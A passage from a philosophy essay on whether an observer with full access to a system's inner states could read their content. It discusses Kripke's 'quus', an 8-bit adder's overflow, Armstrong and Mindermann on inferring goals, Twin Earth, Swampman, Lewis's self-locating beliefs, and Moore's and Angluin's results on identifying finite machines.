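One objection is that the system's word "kitchen" is causally connected with the kitchen and not with the cellar. Putnam replied that someone could reinterpret the phrase "causally connected" too. Lewis and others answered that the connection itself fixes the reference, whatever anyone's words for it mean. I think they were right, but something still has to determine which connection is relevant. Müller notes that uses of "gold" are causally connected with jewellers' shops and chemistry textbooks as well as with the metal. He follows Putnam in thinking that the speaker's desire to refer to the metal determines which connection matters, but that desire already has content.

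The permutation argument is only a limited problem for the thesis. If reading a belief means saying in which situations it would be true, a reader who uses the ordinary interpretation and one who uses the permuted interpretation give the same answer. They disagree only about what each part of the belief refers to.

Saul Kripke's example in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) goes further, because the choice of interpretation changes which answers are correct. A woman who has never added numbers as large as 57 works out 68 + 57 and gets 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant "quus", a function that gives the ordinary sum if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise. All her earlier answers fit either function, so the sceptic asks what makes 125 the right answer, given what she meant.

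Her disposition to answer 125 doesn't settle whether she meant addition, because she has no disposition to add numbers too long to take in during a lifetime, and she is disposed to make some mistakes. If she tends to forget to carry, then on a theory based on her dispositions alone, she is correctly computing a function for which forgetting to carry gives the right results. For a finite machine, a complete transition table removes the uncertainty about untested cases because it contains them all, but it doesn't show which entries, if any, are mistakes.

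### An adder that returns 44

According to Egan's *How to Think about Mental Content*, a device computes addition if some mapping from its physical states to numbers makes its state changes match sums. An 8-bit adder takes two rows of eight bits and returns another row of eight. Given 11001000 and 01100100, which are 200 and 100 in ordinary binary, it returns 00101100, which is 44. The sum, 300, needs nine bits (100101100), and the adder drops the leading 1, which is worth 256.

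The adder may therefore be adding and overflowing, meaning the result is too big for the space. Or it may be correctly adding modulo 256, as on a clock face with 256 hours, where 255 + 1 is 0. It may also be adding a negative number, since in two's complement, a common code for negative numbers, 11001000 stands for −56, and −56 + 100 is 44. Stoica points out that processors use this code to subtract with circuits designed for adding.

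| What the bits stand for | What the adder is supposed to compute | Its answer here | Wrong answers among all 65,536 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 255 | the sum | 200 + 100 = 44, wrong | 32,640 |
| 0 to 255 | the sum modulo 256 | 200 + 100 = 44, right | none |
| −128 to 127 | the sum | −56 + 100 = 44, right | 16,384 |

A rule that always preferred the interpretation with the fewest errors would favor the modular reading, which makes the adder perfect, but it would also make it impossible for any machine to go wrong. For example, an adder with one output bit stuck at 0 would count as perfectly computing the function "add modulo 256 and set that bit to 0".

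The adder's purpose seems to matter more. If it totals prices in pence in a shop till, then 44p is the wrong total for goods priced at 200p and 100p. If it tracks the position of a wheel with 256 notches, then 44 is correct, because turning the wheel 200 notches from notch 0 and then another 100 leaves it at notch 44. The adder's table is the same in both cases. If the adder is lying in a drawer and has never been used, it may be neither totalling prices nor tracking a wheel.

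### Any goal fits any behaviour

The same problem arises with what a system wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who knows an agent's policy, meaning what the agent would do in every situation. The observer wants to split the policy into a reward function, which scores actions by how well they serve the agent's goals, and a planner, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the agent's rationality and biases.

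Any reward function fits any policy, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce that policy. The heater controller illustrates three other results. Its policy is to turn the heater on when the stored reading is cold and off when it is warm. On a rational interpretation, those actions score 1, all others score 0, and the controller picks the action with the highest score. On an anti-rational interpretation, those actions score −1, all others score 0, and the controller picks the action with the lowest score. On a goalless interpretation, every action scores 0 and the controller follows its rule. All these interpretations predict the same behaviour in every situation.

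Choosing the simplest reading does not rule out the rational, anti-rational or goalless ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and reward function together. Applying the planner to the reward function gives the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The three readings need only a few instructions beyond the policy, so they are about as simple as possible.

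A sensible account of a human being is probably longer, because it must include facts about her biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and an accurate account would have to give the size of the effect and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that such accounts are longer. Their support is mostly qualitative, and they note that length depends on the choice of programming language. Their result about opposites is firmer. If we reverse every score in the sensible account and have the planner reverse them back before using them, the new account is barely longer, but in it the person wants the opposite of everything she really wants.

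Someone who makes these mistakes while trying to help could do harm. If an agent doesn't know a person's reward function, then whatever it does, there is a possible reward function for which its loss is at least half the greatest possible loss. Yet people often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people must therefore share assumptions about goals and rationality that they did not learn from observation alone.

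### Whether full access helps

Armstrong and Mindermann's observer knows only the agent's behaviour, while the observer in the thesis can see every internal part. Inspecting the parts helps with some of the rival readings. It would distinguish the machine that tests for primes from the one that always outputs zero. A chess program might store a score for each position and search for moves that lead to high scores. If changing the scores changes its moves, something inside the program works as a goal, so the goalless reading looks much less plausible.

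The anti-rational reading is harder to rule out. An interpreter can accept every fact about the circuits and still say that the score measures how much the program dislikes a position, and that the program searches diligently for positions it dislikes. To reject this reading, we need a principle such as that a system generally wants whatever its search is organised to achieve. That principle is sensible, and Lewis's rationalization principle comes close to it, but nobody could discover it by probing the chips.

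If a woman knows that she wants tea, a perfect copy of her brain should contain that knowledge, along with whatever makes her want tea and say that she does. To learn from the copy that she wants tea, an observer still has to assume that people's sincere reports of their wants are mostly true. Hardly anyone would refuse to assume this, but the observer can't confirm it from the copy, because on the anti-rational reading the woman would have the same brain and say the same words.

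In the argument for the thesis, the observer already has a correct theory of content, which would include any such principle. Armstrong and Mindermann's result means she couldn't derive that theory just by watching the system. A theory could still be correct, and there are three serious proposals for what might settle the remaining choices.

### Natural meanings, histories and patterns

Lewis proposed that some properties are more natural than others and that, other things being equal, the correct interpretation assigns the more natural ones. Being cold is a more natural property than being a room whose neighbour is cold, and addition is more natural than quaddition, the function the sceptic called quus. If these distinctions exist in nature, they don't depend on anyone's choice of words. The proposal therefore deals well with Putnam's reshuffled rooms and Kripke's sceptic. It helps less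 with the controller in the drawer, because cold and warm are about equally natural. It also doesn't clearly favour ordinary addition over addition modulo 256, because mathematicians have good uses for both.

Teleological theories, such as Ruth Millikan's, handle the controller better because they appeal to selection history. On these theories, a state's meaning depends on what states of that type did that explains why systems with them survived or why people kept copying those systems. If a manufacturer kept making the controller because it heated cold rooms, then the value of the reading bit that the sensor produced in cold rooms means cold, even when the controller is later left in a drawer. This history also counts against saying that the controller was trying to keep rooms cold and failing.

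A system's history may not settle what its states mean either. A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things, and its ancestors survived because most of those things were flies, which are food. The state that triggers its tongue could represent a fly, food, or something small and dark, because all three were usually present together when the mechanism evolved. The adder's history is just as ambiguous if the manufacturer sold the same chip for tills and for wheels.

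In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett is more relaxed about such ties. He argued that data contain a pattern if some description of them is shorter than an item-by-item list, and that the description may be useful even if it gets some items wrong. Beliefs and desires are patterns in what people do. They are there whether or not anyone notices them, which is why his Martians were missing something despite their predictions. But the same data can contain two patterns, so two interpreters may describe a person differently, each accepting different exceptions. Dennett thought there need be no deeper fact about which of them has found the person's real beliefs.

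For example, "it adds" is a far shorter description of the adder than a list of its 65,536 results, but it is wrong when the total exceeds 255. "It adds modulo 256" is slightly longer but has no exceptions. If the adder is used in a till where the total rarely exceeds 255p, the exceptions hardly ever matter, and the shorter description may be better.

Dennett's tolerance of exceptions also gives him a partial answer to Armstrong and Mindermann, whose readings must all reproduce the policy exactly. "She wants to win" is much shorter than a complete policy for chess and still predicts many of a player's moves. But it is only a few words shorter than "she wants to lose and always does the opposite of what would achieve it."

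### What an observer could still read

Suppose a state's content is whatever the best interpretation assigns to it, and two interpretations are equally good. An observer who knows both, and knows that neither is better, has missed nothing about the state's content. Similarly, someone who knows a temperature in both Fahrenheit and Celsius isn't missing a fact about which number is the real one.

An interpretation can be the best by some standard even if nobody has thought of it, just as a puzzle can have a shortest solution that nobody has found. This answers the objection that interpretations need interpreters, whose thoughts would need further interpreters, and so on. Stoica raises a different objection. He argues that a computer's thoughts would be ambiguous even about a number, whereas human thoughts are not, and concludes that the human mind is not a computation. His examples show that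 a computer's states are ambiguous when considered in isolation. They are weaker evidence about a machine connected to a till or a wheel, because the connection rules out many of the alternative interpretations.

If content is partly indeterminate, the thesis is false as a claim that every state has a single content. A more careful version could still be true, in which the observer can say, for any state *s* and sentence *p*, whether McCarthy's B(*s*, *p*) is true on all the best interpretations, false on all of them, or true on some and false on others. For a chip used both in tills and on wheels, the output might stand for 44 on every good interpretation, while only some interpretations imply that the chip has made a mistake. A correct reading would include that disagreement.

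The thesis faces a worse threat from the opposite view, that each state has one true content which no physical or computational fact fixes. If that view is right, an observer could know the whole table, the wiring to the outside world, the history and every interpretation that fits equally well, and still be unable to tell which interpretation was true. Those who hold this view have to reject Lewis's presupposition about physically identical Karls. Those who accept the presupposition can say that the observer needs more than the table, because the connection to a sensor and a heater rules out reading "cold" as "warm".

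## Contents that depend on the surroundings, and contents an observer cannot think

An engineer moves the heater controller chip from the living-room wall to a freezer. Its new sensor sends a 1 when the freezer gets too warm and a 0 when it is cold enough, and its output now drives a buzzer. The chip's transition table has not changed, but its states now seem to be about something else.

| Reading bit, output bit | In the heater controller | In the freezer alarm |
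|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | room cold, heater off | freezer too warm, buzzer silent |
| 1, 1 | room cold, heater on | freezer too warm, buzzer sounding |
| 0, 0 | room warm, heater off | freezer cold enough, buzzer silent |
| 0, 1 | room warm, heater on | freezer cold enough, buzzer sounding |

When the chip lay in a drawer, several interpretations fitted it equally well. Once it is installed, one interpretation is obvious, but an observer who sees only the chip can't tell which installation it belongs to. If she finds the bits at 1 and 0, she has the same evidence whether the chip is in the heater controller or the alarm, so she has to give the same answer for both, even though "the room is cold" is right only for the heater controller.

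Wide content depends partly on a system's surroundings, while narrow content depends only on its inside. Externalism is the view that at least some content is wide. If it is true, an observer who knows the inside of a system perfectly and nothing else can't read all of its states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* suggests that most people, on reflection, would say that all content is narrow. Descartes, after all, could suppose that his beliefs would be exactly the same even if the world was nothing like he thought.

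### The same inside, different thoughts

In "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975), Putnam argued that even a whole human mind can fit two different settings, so this problem may not be limited to very simple systems. Complexity does seem to rule out some settings, since a mind with thousands of connected beliefs about freezers, frozen peas and buzzers would make little sense in a living-room wall.

Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet almost exactly like ours, where the liquid in the lakes and seas is a different compound from H2O, which he called XYZ. It tastes like water and quenches thirst, and in 1750 nobody on either planet knew enough chemistry to tell the two apart. Oscar, who lives on Earth in that year, has a double on Twin Earth with the same feelings and inner monologue. Yet Oscar's word "water" applies to H2O, and his double's applies to XYZ. Putnam thought their scientists would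 have needed about fifty years to discover that the two men understood the word differently.

His reason was that "water" applies to whatever is the same liquid as most of the stuff that speakers in the community have called water. Finding out whether two samples are the same liquid can take a great deal of research. If someone had handed Oscar a glass of XYZ, he would have called it water and been mistaken.

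The water example has two weak points. A human body is mostly water, so the two men couldn't be exact copies. One could also insist that "water" covers any liquid similar enough to drink and sail on. Putnam's elm example avoids both problems. He admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still applied only to elms, because he relied on other people who could tell them apart. If speakers on Twin Earth used the two words the other way round, a molecule-for-molecule copy of Putnam there would mean beeches by "elm". To interpret either man's word, an observer would have to know about the trees and the experts as well as the man's brain.

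Putnam's argument was about the meanings of words. Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, made a similar argument about beliefs. In Burge's example, a man has many true beliefs about his arthritis, such as that it hurts more in his wrists than in his ankles. He also fears it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, and he accepts the correction.

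Burge then supposes that the man had lived the same life, with the same body and the same pains, and had heard the same words, but among people who used "arthritis" for a wider range of ailments, including some outside the joints. In that case, Burge argues, the man would have had no beliefs about arthritis, since none of his words would have meant it. What he told his doctor about his thigh could have been true. An observer who knew everything about his body would therefore also need to know how doctors and dictionaries used the word.

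Davidson doubted this, partly because he had once made a similar mistake himself, thinking that only inflammation caused by calcium deposits counted as arthritis. If he and a better-informed friend had both said, "Carl has arthritis," Burge would say that they had expressed the same belief. Davidson replied that anyone passing the news to a distant doctor would need to add what Davidson thought arthritis was, which suggests that the beliefs differed. McKinsey, in *Curing Folk Psychology of 'Arthritis'*, also thinks that the case shows much less than people on both sides have claimed. Davidson's objection is a good one, because people often report each other's beliefs loosely. But it doesn't help the observer who sees only the inside, since Davidson agreed with Putnam that what we mean depends partly on the circumstances in which we learned our words.

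Davidson's own example was Swampman. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson is standing nearby. It reduces his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. Swampman greets Davidson's friends, moves into his house and seems to write articles about interpretation. Nobody can tell the difference. Davidson held that Swampman nevertheless means nothing by "house" and has no thoughts, because he has no history of contact with houses or anything else. He did not deny that artificial things could think, but Swampman would first need time to acquire a history.

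If Davidson is right, an observer could know everything about Swampman's brain and his present surroundings and still credit him with thoughts he doesn't have. To avoid this mistake, she would also need to know that he was an hour old. The same problem could arise with programs. A program restored from a backup gets its memory from the original, so it arguably shares the original's history. If random faults put the same bits into another machine, that machine would be a digital Swampman, and inspecting its memory wouldn't reveal the difference.

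Many people find it hard to believe that Swampman has no thoughts, since he would find his way home as easily as Davidson. If content depends mainly on use, he could have thoughts from the start. The observer would then need to know less about his history, though she might still need to know what was around him.

Thoughts can depend on the surroundings for their content and still be in the head. Davidson compares them to sunburn, which is a condition of the skin but must be caused by the sun. Two patches of skin can be exactly alike even though only one is sunburnt, and a scientist who knows everything about their present state but nothing about their past can't tell which one it is. Similarly, an observer with full access to Oscar's brain may find the state that is his belief about water, and describe every molecule of it, without being able to tell that it is about water.

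Oscar can say what his thought is about without knowing any chemistry. If someone asks what he is thinking of, he answers "water", and he is right, because his answer gets its meaning from the same lakes as his thought. His double gives the same answer and is also right. An observer from a third planet lacks this advantage because she learned her words somewhere else.

### Adding the surroundings, or doing without them

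The simplest reply is to let the observer look beyond the system's present state, as the argument for the thesis already does. She can find out what the sensor is attached to, what the lakes contain, how people use the word, and how the system came to be in its present state.

This is reasonable, but it makes the task much larger. Chalmers points out that it may not be obvious in advance how to specify the environment, and that some of the relevant facts may be unknown. On most externalist theories, a thought about Julius Caesar, who died two thousand years ago, depends on a chain of books and conversations that leads back to him. Parts of that chain may have left no trace. The number of states in the mind does not limit how far the observer may have to look.

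The interpreter could instead settle for narrow content. Oscar and his double both think of the clear, drinkable liquid that fills the lakes around here, and both go to the pump when they are thirsty. Chalmers holds that all mental states have narrow content as well as wide content. He suggests that for most purposes of interpretation we could replace "water" with a description such as "the clear liquid around here" and lose little. He also allows the interpreter to use facts about the environment where they are available and such descriptions where they aren't.

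Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, gives a reason to prefer narrow content. He says we assign contents to beliefs to describe states of the head by their causes and effects, and contents that also depended on anything else would not serve that purpose. He accepts that the meanings of words might depend on the surroundings, but concludes only that a sentence's meaning can be a poor guide to the belief behind it. Someone who can't tell elms from beeches may say "Elms are threatened by disease" and believe something less specific than the sentence means.

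Narrow content is hard to specify. The words in Chalmers's description may have wide content themselves, since a person could misunderstand "liquid" slightly, as Burge's patient misunderstood "arthritis". Putnam's beliefs about elms are even harder to describe, because he associated little more with "elm" than a common deciduous tree, and his idea of a beech was the same. A description could distinguish his beliefs about elms from those about beeches by mentioning what people call the trees, but it would then be partly about words.

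In *Psychosemantics* (1987), the philosopher Jerry Fodor proposed that narrow content is a rule that gives a wide content for each setting. Oscar's rule yields a thought about H2O on Earth and one about XYZ on Twin Earth. Fodor accepted that we can't state the shared content outright, because any sentence we use already has a wide content. For the chip, the rule would be something like "whatever the sensor is watching has passed the point at which the output should come on". That is true of both the heater controller and the alarm, but it is barely informative. A richer mind would give us more to report, because its states are connected in more ways.

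Philosophers still disagree about whether narrow content exists. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* calls externalism the more popular position, but adds that Chalmers, Gabriel Segal and others have versions of narrow content that may escape the usual objections. *Is Narrow Content's "Narrow Content" Narrow Content?* (Bourget and Mendelovici 2021) reports that Juhani Yli-Vakkuri and John Hawthorne argue that every theory of narrow content is either false or of no interest.

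"Of no interest" seems too strong here. The narrow description is enough for an observer who wants to know why Oscar walks to the pump, but to find out whether his belief is true, she has to know what is in the pump.

### A mind in a simulated world

A virtual mind may have virtual surroundings, as McCarthy's Life robots do. An observer with full access to the computer sees both the robots and their whole world. If she also has the starting state, she can rerun the world's history. Externalism seems much less of an obstacle when the surroundings are in the same memory as the mind.

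She still has to decide what the mind's thoughts are about. Suppose a virtual mind has always lived in a simulated house and judges that the kitchen is cold. The program stores the kitchen's temperature as the number 12 in a memory cell. The judgement might be about a simulated kitchen or about the computer's state. Someone who thinks only ordinary kitchens count as kitchens might say the judgement is false.

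Chalmers has argued, in "The Matrix as Metaphysics" and later in *Reality+* (2022), that virtual objects are real objects made of bits. A person who had spent her whole life in a simulation would have mostly true beliefs, because her word "kitchen" would refer to the digital thing that had always caused her experiences of kitchens. If she discovered that her world was a simulation, she would still be right that kitchens exist, and she would have learned what they are made of, much as people once learned that water is H2O.

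On this view, the simulated kitchen is a pattern in the computer's states, so an observer doesn't have to choose between the two. But she shouldn't write in her log that the mind believes a certain memory cell contains a 12. The mind may not know what a memory cell is, and if the computer moved the number to a different cell, the mind's belief would still be about the same kitchen.

Chalmers's account fits well with externalism, since ordinary kitchens have had nothing to do with how this mind came to use the word. Putnam argued similarly in *Reason, Truth and History* that if a brain has always been in a vat, its word "vat" can't refer to vats, because it has never had the right sort of contact with any.

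The observer may still need to look outside the computer. Suppose someone scanned a human brain yesterday and put the resulting mind into the simulated house. Its word "kitchen" got its meaning from ordinary kitchens, so when it thinks that it is standing in one, it is probably wrong, at least at first. In principle, its memory could match the memory of a mind that had always lived in the house. The observer couldn't distinguish their beliefs without knowing what had happened before the simulation began, and the computer may hold no record of that.

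Language models pose a related problem, because their inputs and outputs are mostly text. Chalmers asks whether their attitudes are mainly about words or also about the world, and calls the question tricky. He thinks they can represent at least the structure of the world beyond language, and that they arguably inherit meanings from the language they use. If they do inherit meanings this way, an observer who knew every number in the model would still not know how speakers of the language have used their words, which is part of what gives the model's states their content.

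### Thoughts the observer cannot think

Even an observer who knew all the relevant facts might be unable to think the content she was trying to report. The question is then whether she could know that the content existed.

In "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?" (1974), the philosopher Thomas Nagel concluded that there may be facts that no human concept can capture, and that we can have good reason to believe such facts exist. His example was the experience of bats, which find their way by shrieking and listening for echoes. A person can imagine hanging upside down in an attic and catching insects in her mouth, but this tells her only what it would be like for her to behave like a bat, not what it is like for the bat.

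An engineer studying a bat's brain might establish that one state represents a moth two metres ahead, flying left. She can easily think that content, even though she can't have the bat's experience of the echo. Lacking that experience limits her reading of the bat's mind only if the experience is part of what the bat's perception represents.

Chalmers suggests that when a perception has contents that go beyond language, we might specify them in less than fully rich terms, for instance by describing redness mathematically. He also allows for contents that aren't like sentences, such as a mouse's map of its surroundings, which we could perhaps describe as a spatial structure. He thinks some contents may need a new notation, which could work similarly. An observer who can say exactly when the mouse's map is accurate has interpreted it, even if she couldn't use it to find her way.

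Colin McGinn went further than Nagel. In "Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?" (1989), he called a mind cognitively closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never let it grasp that property. Monkeys are closed to the property of being an electron, even though their bodies contain electrons. McGinn thought that humans are closed to whatever property of the brain explains consciousness, though we can know that such a property exists. If he was right, we could correctly report that a less limited mind was thinking about that property, much as the secretary reports that a mathematician is thinking about the Riemann hypothesis. But the secretary could study mathematics to understand the hypothesis, while no amount of study would let us grasp the property.

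A defender of the thesis can reply that it only requires some sufficiently capable observer. The mind that has the content can think it, and a larger observer could have all of that mind's concepts and more. But it may not be enough for the observer to run a copy of the mind inside herself, because the copy might think the thought while she did not.

In "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974), Davidson argued against the idea that some beings might have concepts so different from ours that we could translate nothing they said. Such beings would have a language whose sentences were largely true but untranslatable. Davidson thought we could not understand truth in a language apart from translation. To explain truth for German, for example, we have to say things like "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white", whose second half translates the German sentence. He concluded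 that we would have no good reason to call something a language if none of it could be translated into ours.

Davidson also considered languages that we could translate only in part. Even when we interpret the speakers charitably, some of their sentences may still seem odd. We can take such a sentence to express either a strange concept or a strange belief about familiar things. Davidson argued that no evidence could force us to choose the strange concept.

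Nagel replied in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) by imagining people whose minds never develop beyond those of nine-year-olds. They have a language and can discover many truths, but there are other truths they could never understand. If one of them suspected that such truths existed, he would be right, even though he couldn't say what they were. Nagel saw no reason to think that ordinary adults were in a fundamentally different position.

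The two arguments conflict less than they seem to. Davidson's argument is strongest for a mind that is entirely foreign to us, because we would have little reason to think it had beliefs at all. Nagel's example concerns minds that have much in common. Suppose an observer can interpret most of what a virtual mind thinks about its house, its plans and its neighbours. She then finds other states that respond to evidence and guide its actions just as its other beliefs do, but she can find no sentence that fits them. Their connections with the states she can read would give her good grounds for saying that they have content.

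### Two gods on two mountains

Thoughts about oneself seem to be a clear case of contents that an outsider can't share. Lewis describes two gods who each know every proposition that is true in their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Both know that a god on the tallest mountain throws down manna, but neither knows which of the two gods he is.

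Lewis uses "proposition" to mean the set of possible worlds in which the thing believed is true. If one of the gods found out that he was the one with the manna, he would learn something, but he wouldn't rule out any more worlds, because he had already ruled out all but his own. Lewis concluded that the object of such a belief is a property that the believer ascribes to himself, in this case living on the tallest mountain. He extended the account to all beliefs, so that someone who believes that snow is white ascribes to himself the property of living in a world where snow is white.

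One might object that the gods do lack a proposition. There may be a second world, exactly like the first except that the gods have changed places, and neither god knows which of these worlds is his. Lewis answered that even if a god knew he was in the first world, he still wouldn't know which of its two mountains he was on.

This helps with narrow content too. The "around here" in "the clear liquid around here" picks out different places for Oscar and his double, so the two men can think the same thing while only one of them is right. On Lewis's account, each ascribes to himself the property of living near lakes of clear liquid. Two heater controllers in the same house, one in the kitchen and one in the cellar, can likewise be in the same state, amounting to "it is cold here", when only the cellar is cold. (The kitchen's sensor may be in a draught.)

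Suppose the god on the tallest mountain works out where he lives. An outside reader can identify his new state, say which property he ascribes to himself, and check whether he has it. She can also grasp the content, since she knows what it would be to live on the tallest mountain and could wrongly believe it of herself. But she can't acquire his knowledge by believing the same thing, because "I live on the tallest mountain" would be false if she thought it. She can correctly think "he lives on the tallest mountain", but he has learned something more than a fact about one of the gods.

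She therefore has to keep the "I" in her record. If she wrote only that the god on the tallest mountain lives on the tallest mountain, she would be recording something he had known all along, and her record wouldn't explain why he had just stopped looking for his thunderbolts.

Thoughts about the present raise a similar problem. Lewis describes an insomniac who knows that he is awake for the whole night of 13–14 February 1978, but keeps wondering what time it is. If he looks at a clock at 3:49, he learns that it is 3:49 now. Someone reading his thoughts at breakfast would be wrong to believe that it is 3:49 now. She can record that at 3:49 he believed it was 3:49, provided her log gives the time of each thought.

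Lewis also borrows an example from the philosopher John Perry about a madman named Heimson who believes that he is David Hume. Suppose that Heimson's head matches Hume's in every way that bears on what he believes. Lewis holds that the two men then believe the same thing, since each ascribes to himself the property of being Hume, but only Hume is right. A reader with full access to both heads would attribute the same belief to each man, and would have to look outside their heads to find out whose belief was true.

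## What it takes to work out a finite machine

A reader with full access to Hume's and Heimson's heads has a great advantage over someone who can only watch what a system does. The observer has to work out which states the system has before she can ask what they mean. Even a reader who can see every part may need more time than anyone has to work out the system.

### Testing a sealed machine

One tick is enough to show which state the heater controller was in. Suppose the engineer knows its transition table, in 1s and 0s, but can't open the case. The output wire carries 0, so the heater bit is 0. She feeds in any reading and waits for the tick. The new output always equals the old reading bit, so if the new output is 1, the controller started with its reading bit at 1 and its heater bit at 0.

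She has to look at the wire before the tick, because the tick overwrites the heater bit and nothing afterwards depends on its old value. If she forgets, she can't recover that value with any later test.

The mathematician Edward Moore showed in "Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines" (1956) that such losses are sometimes unavoidable. In some machines, an experimenter can tell any two states apart, yet no experiment on a single copy is sure to reveal which state it started in. Moore's example had four states, but three are enough.

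An engineer has a sealed box with a ball in its left, middle or right compartment. Pressing the left button makes a light flash if the ball is on the left, and pressing the right button makes it flash if the ball is on the right. Either press also rolls the ball into the middle. If she knows that the ball is either on the left or in the middle, she can find out which by pressing left. For any other pair of compartments, she can also find out with one press of the correct button. But if the ball could be in any of the three, she may not be able to find out where it started. If she presses left and sees no flash, the ball was in the middle or on the right, but it is now in the middle either way, so more presses won't help. If she presses right first and sees no flash, she can't find out whether the ball started on the left or in the middle.

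Moore compared this to the uncertainty principle in physics, where measuring one quantity disturbs another. With two boxes in the same starting state, the engineer could press left on one and right on the other. Virtual minds are unusually easy to study this way because anyone with access to the computer can copy a program's memory and restart it as often as she likes.

All this assumes that she knows the table. Moore also proved that an experimenter without the table cannot identify a machine by any finite experiment unless she knows some limit on its number of states. If a sealed box behaves like a heater controller for 1,000 ticks, it may be one, but it may also contain a counter that turns the heater on for good at tick 1,001. A longer test would rule out that counter, but not one that runs past the end of the test.

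A limit on the number of states makes the list of candidates finite. A table with four states, two inputs and two outputs has eight entries, each with eight possible values (four next states times two outputs). There are therefore 8^8 possible tables, about 17 million, many of which differ only in how they name the states. If the machine can always get from any state to any other, a single long enough experiment will identify the right table, apart from the names and any states that behave exactly alike. Without that condition, the engineer might blow a fuse and never find out what the machine would have done with the fuse intact.

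### A lock with seven states

"Long enough" can be very long. Consider a lock that opens on a six-digit code. It has ten digit keys, a clear key and seven states, one for each number of correct digits entered so far, from none to six. Each correct digit moves it forward one state, and a wrong digit or the clear key returns it to the start. Once open, it stays open until someone presses clear. Its only output is whether it is open.

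An engineer who knows everything about the lock except the code has a million codes to try, and each failed attempt rules out only one of them. At five seconds per attempt, she might need 58 days. A seventh digit would add only one state but multiply the time by ten.

With the case open, she could do the job in a few minutes. Six of the states take a digit, and for each one she has to find out which of ten keys moves the machine on. That means reading 60 entries in a table.

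### Learning from a teacher

In *Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples*, Angluin (1987) showed how to learn a sealed machine efficiently if a teacher will answer two kinds of question. In a membership query, the learner asks about one sequence of inputs, for example whether the heater is on after two cold readings. In an equivalence query, the learner guesses the whole machine, and the teacher either accepts the guess or gives a sequence of inputs for which it is wrong.

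The learner keeps a chart with a row for each input sequence she has tried and a column for each follow-up. If two sequences have different rows, they must lead to different states. Her algorithm has five steps:

1. Fill in the chart with membership queries.
2. Extend each sequence by one input. If an extended sequence has a row unlike any already in the chart, add it as a new state.
3. If two sequences have the same row but one more input makes their rows differ, add a column for the follow-up that separates them.
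4. When steps 2 and 3 turn up nothing more, treat each different row as a state and submit the resulting machine as a guess.
5. If the teacher gives a counterexample, add it and all its beginnings to the chart, and go back to step 1.

For example, suppose the learner can restart the heater controller in warm/off whenever she likes and always checks at the end whether the heater is on. Her chart starts with one column, for whether the heater is on now. The heater is off at the start and still off after one reading of either kind, because it lags by one tick. Her first guess is therefore a one-state machine whose heater never comes on.

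The teacher rejects this and gives the counterexample "cold, cold", after which the heater is on. The learner adds "cold, cold" and "cold" to her chart. "Cold" now has the same row as no readings, but one more cold reading turns the heater on after "cold" and leaves it off after no readings. She therefore adds a column for the result of one more cold reading. "Cold, warm" then has a row she hasn't seen before, which gives her a fourth state. Her second guess is correct.

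| Readings so far | Heater now | Heater after one more cold reading | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | off | off | warm/off |
| cold | off | on | cold/off |
| cold, cold | on | on | cold/on |
| cold, warm | on | off | warm/on |

The two columns match the controller's two bits, although the learner never opened the case. She needed two guesses and the answers for 14 sequences. She would have got the same chart if the inputs had been 1 and 0, so she has learned how the states work but not what they represent.

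Every rejected guess leads to at least one new state, so a machine with *n* distinguishable states takes at most *n* guesses. The number of membership queries is also manageable, because it grows polynomially, not exponentially, with *n* and the length of the longest counterexample. Fisman writes in *Inferring Regular Languages and ω-Languages* that engineers use the algorithm to design and check systems, where scale is one of the challenges.

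The learner relies heavily on the teacher's counterexamples. If she is studying the lock and guesses that it never opens, the teacher can correct her only by telling her the code. That single answer saves her up to a million attempts. An engineer without a teacher could test the same guess on codes picked at random, but 1,000 of them would have only about one chance in 1,000 of including the right one. She would probably go on believing that the lock never opens, since her guess is wrong for only one code in a million.

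Other kinds of answer can help nearly as much. In *Queries and Concept Learning*, Angluin (1988) also studied disjointness queries, which ask whether a given set has nothing in common with the set the learner is looking for. For the lock, one such question is whether every code beginning with 4 fails to open it. Finding each digit takes at most nine yes-or-no answers, so finding the whole code takes at most 54.

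### Turing's sixteen-figure numbers

Turing set a similar problem, without a teacher, in "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950). To the objection that people can't be machines because no set of rules governs everything they do, he replied that our failure to find such rules is poor evidence that there are none. He had written a program for the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage. Given a sixteen-figure number, it returned another within two seconds. Turing defied anyone to learn enough from these outputs to predict the output for an untried number.

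Turing thought that if people could generally discover a machine's rules by watching it, they should be able to do so within a reasonable time, such as a thousand years. At two seconds per reply, a thousand years allows about 16 billion replies. But there are 10^16 sixteen-figure numbers (counting those that start with zeros), and trying them all would take more than 600 million years. Listing the possible programs wouldn't help either. Even if each of the 1,000 units of storage held only one bit, there would be 2^1000 ways to fill them.

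Turing did not prove that his program was as hard to predict as he claimed, and some programs, such as one that doubles its input, are easy to work out from their outputs. But modern ciphers are good evidence that he was right that a small program can be that hard to predict. Cryptographers design them so that nobody can predict new outputs from any practical number of old ones, and the best have withstood decades of attempts to do so.

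The argument, now known as Turing's wager, has come up again in connection with brain imaging. The neuroscientist Henry Markram told a conference in 2009 that it was possible to build a human brain within ten years, but no one did so in that time. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expected science to produce accurate simulations of the mind this century. Andrew Thwaites and colleagues disputed such claims in "The difficult legacy of Turing's wager" (2017).

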